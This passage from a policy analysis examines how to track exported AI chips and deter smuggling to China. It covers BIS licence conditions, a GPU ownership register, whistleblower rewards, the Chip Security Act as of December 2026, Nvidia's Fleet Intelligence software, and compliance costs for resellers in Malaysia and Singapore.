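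Licence conditions are the quickest way to require reports. BIS could approve a shipment of 64 servers to Malaysia on condition that the exporter obtains a receipt listing every serial number within four weeks and tells BIS if it doesn't. Breaking the condition would violate the licence, so BIS could refuse the exporter's next application. The Malaysian consignee would owe the receipt to the exporter under their contract, so BIS wouldn't have to give orders to a foreign company. But Hao Global bought its GPUs inside the United States and Flying Tiger bought its servers inside Taiwan, so neither purchase would have needed the kind of licence that BIS now requires for Malaysia.

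A regulation could cover domestic sales too. BIS would normally have to give the public 60 days and then another 30 to comment on a new reporting form, and show that the information justifies the time companies need to report it. It can move faster when it claims urgency, as it did with the November rule, which took effect before the comment period ended. A regulation is also the natural way to require carriers to file the monthly reports Harithas proposes, because carriers do not apply for export licences for the chips they carry.

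A register would track each GPU after delivery. The manufacturer would create an entry with the GPU's serial number and first owner. When the owner sold it, both seller and buyer would confirm the transfer, as many countries require for cars, and the seller would stay responsible for the GPU until the buyer confirmed. Gigabyte's trace stopped at its Malaysian customer because nobody outside that company knew who the next owner was. A register would show the next owner, or else the Malaysian customer would have to account for the 72 missing GPUs.

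Lenders and manufacturers could give honest owners a reason to keep their registry entries up to date. A bank that accepts servers as security for a loan could use the registry to check that the borrower owns them and that nobody else has borrowed against them, so registered servers would be easier to finance and worth more at resale. Manufacturers could also refuse warranty repairs on unregistered GPUs. These incentives would not influence a buyer in China who has paid in cash and never expected a warranty. As with losses in transit, somebody would have to check claims that chips had been scrapped or stolen before closing their entries.

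Congress is also considering paying people who report smuggling. The Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026 and sent it to the House. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, whistleblowers would receive between 10% and 30% of the fines that result from their information, and BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. A $10 million fine would yield $1 million to $3 million, far more than the sales bonuses that the two Supermicro employees received in the Keelung case. Encryption and registers do not address false entries, but the bill would give the people who know about them, usually those who helped write them, a reason to report them.

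### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Its House sponsors are Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence authorisation bill, along with two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, and that the administration had not endorsed any of the three. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last congressional leader to agree to include all three in the final package, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it, though Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill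 every year for half a century.

The bill's text has changed since its sponsors introduced it in May 2025. The original version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that controlled chips be equipped, before export, with a way to verify their location. Exporters would have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its declared location, or had been diverted to another user or tampered with. Commerce could also keep a basic chip register, recording each exported chip's location and current end user, and require exporters to supply the information.

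The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 included location verification, the duty to report credible information about diversion, and a study of further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. According to Eastland, the measure heading for the final package requires a location tracking "or inventory monitoring mechanism". Inventory monitoring could be important for matching because it might allow a company to account for its chips by serial number through software or audits. This would cover boxed servers that cannot respond to a location check. Congress had not yet published the package, so it was unclear how the final text defines inventory monitoring and whether Commerce keeps its power to maintain a record.

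The reporting duty applies only when a company obtains credible information, and a seller that never asks for a receipt may never obtain any. Under Harithas's monthly reports, by contrast, the company has to report a missing receipt. Commerce could close much of this gap when it writes the regulations, for instance by treating an overdue receipt as credible information.

Supporters point mainly to the smuggling cases. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, argues that Chinese AI developers depend heavily on American chips, some of them illegally acquired, and that the Act would help keep those chips from them. Senator Elizabeth Warren says that any chip leaving the United States "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that at the hearing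 on 3 December she also attacked Huang's past assurance that Nvidia had counted Megaspeed's chips, given that some had reportedly turned up in Shanghai. Her point supports compulsory reporting whatever the truth about Megaspeed, because for a long time the only public count of those chips came from Nvidia, which had sold many of them.

### Nvidia's position

Nvidia has opposed some forms of chip tracking but now sells another. In August 2025 it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). It has also said, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*). An industry group that includes Nvidia called chip tracking untested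 and possibly infeasible.

On 30 November 2026, three days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits" and already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Nvidia also said it would keep checking equipment at customers' sites and appoint a chief compliance officer.

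These positions conflict less than they seem to. A kill switch lets someone else turn a chip off, and a secret device works without the owner's knowledge, whereas Fleet Intelligence is software that the customer installs and can see. The security argument against kill switches is serious, but it does not apply to a location check that can only report. The claim that location tracking may be infeasible is much harder to defend now that Nvidia requires some customers to use it.

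The programme still covers few GPUs. By Bloomberg's count, Megaspeed alone imported more than Nvidia says the whole programme covers. The new requirement applies to neoclouds, so it would not have applied to Hao Global or Earthmade, which were trading companies, and a front could avoid it by presenting itself as an ordinary business that wants servers for its own use. Nvidia and its customers also control the data unless BIS audits them, so Nvidia would know that a GPU had stopped reporting well before the government did.

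Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the senators that people had smuggled computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said the problem arose "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). In his written statement, in CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, he admitted that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and committed to sharing information with the government. He also said Nvidia would help establish where its chips went by providing information about those it had shipped, according to NDTV Profit's *Under Oath, Jensen Huang Says He Believes Nvidia Chips Are Being Smuggled*.

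Nvidia decides who gets its scarcest products, so it could require each direct customer to report the next buyer's name and serial numbers, and to pass the same requirement on. These reports would cover sales that Nvidia's invoices don't, since the invoices stop at its direct customers, as Huang says. Gigabyte traced a rack to its buyer in three days. Nvidia also knew of Megaspeed, which was not at the end of a long chain of buyers. Huang told the senators that Nvidia's general counsel had put the company on a no-sale list after some attempts to inspect shipments were blocked. Nvidia learned that something might be wrong because it tried to inspect, and a right to inspect in every sales contract would give it the same warning about other buyers.

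### Small resellers, partner states and customer secrecy

Reporting takes the largest share of income from companies that sell the fewest servers. Suppose a compliance system costs $100,000 a year and a reseller earns a 5% margin on each $280,000 server, or $14,000. A distributor that sells 2,000 servers a year would spend 0.4% of its margin on compliance, while a dealer that sells 20 would spend 36%. The dealer might leave the business, and honest dealers have more reason to leave than those who never intended to file accurate reports.

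Smugglers could exploit an exemption for small sales by splitting their orders. To help small companies, BIS could instead keep the fixed cost of reporting down by providing a free web form that reads serial numbers from a scanner. The buyer of 20 servers a year would then spend a few hours on reporting. Many small companies will still need help. The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls* describes Singapore firms that paid little attention to compliance until customs stopped a shipment, and exporters that relied on their suppliers' declarations of origin and then could not back them up.

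Governments in the region worry about losing investment. Data centres accounted for 35% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that the new US curbs would reduce Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case it considered, with six months of disruption and a quarter of current construction postponed, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Bankers told the same newspaper in mid-November that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled. Singapore's complaint is that the rules are unfair, because American cloud companies there can avoid the licence requirement that applies to local ones such as Singtel. As a result, "two companies in the same building in Singapore could face quite different rules", the economist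 Ramkishen Rajan says in The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*.

These costs come more from licensing and uncertainty than from reporting. A delivery report adds little to them, and could reduce them if BIS offered faster licences to buyers whose past deliveries it had confirmed. Faster licences would give Malaysia and Singapore something in return for sharing their customs records. Kevin Chen, a researcher in Singapore, argues in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* that Washington is increasingly willing to act alone on chips, even at its partners' expense. Partners who expect that will be slower to volunteer information that could lead to more restrictions on their own companies.

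Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia, says most data centre operators are bound by confidentiality agreements with their customers, and that those which only provide the building may not know who uses the computing power. These agreements usually allow disclosures that the law requires, so an operator that has to refuse a voluntary request can often comply with a compulsory one. Cloud companies already share some of this information under private contracts with Nvidia, which asks these partners for some information about their customers and limits Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer.

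Tan wants a secure and confidential channel through which operators can report to the authorities. Reports used to match deliveries would not have to include customers' names. An operator could confirm that 64 servers with the right serial numbers are in its data hall without saying who rents them. Names would be needed only for the newer question of remote use, where BIS wants to know the customer's identity.
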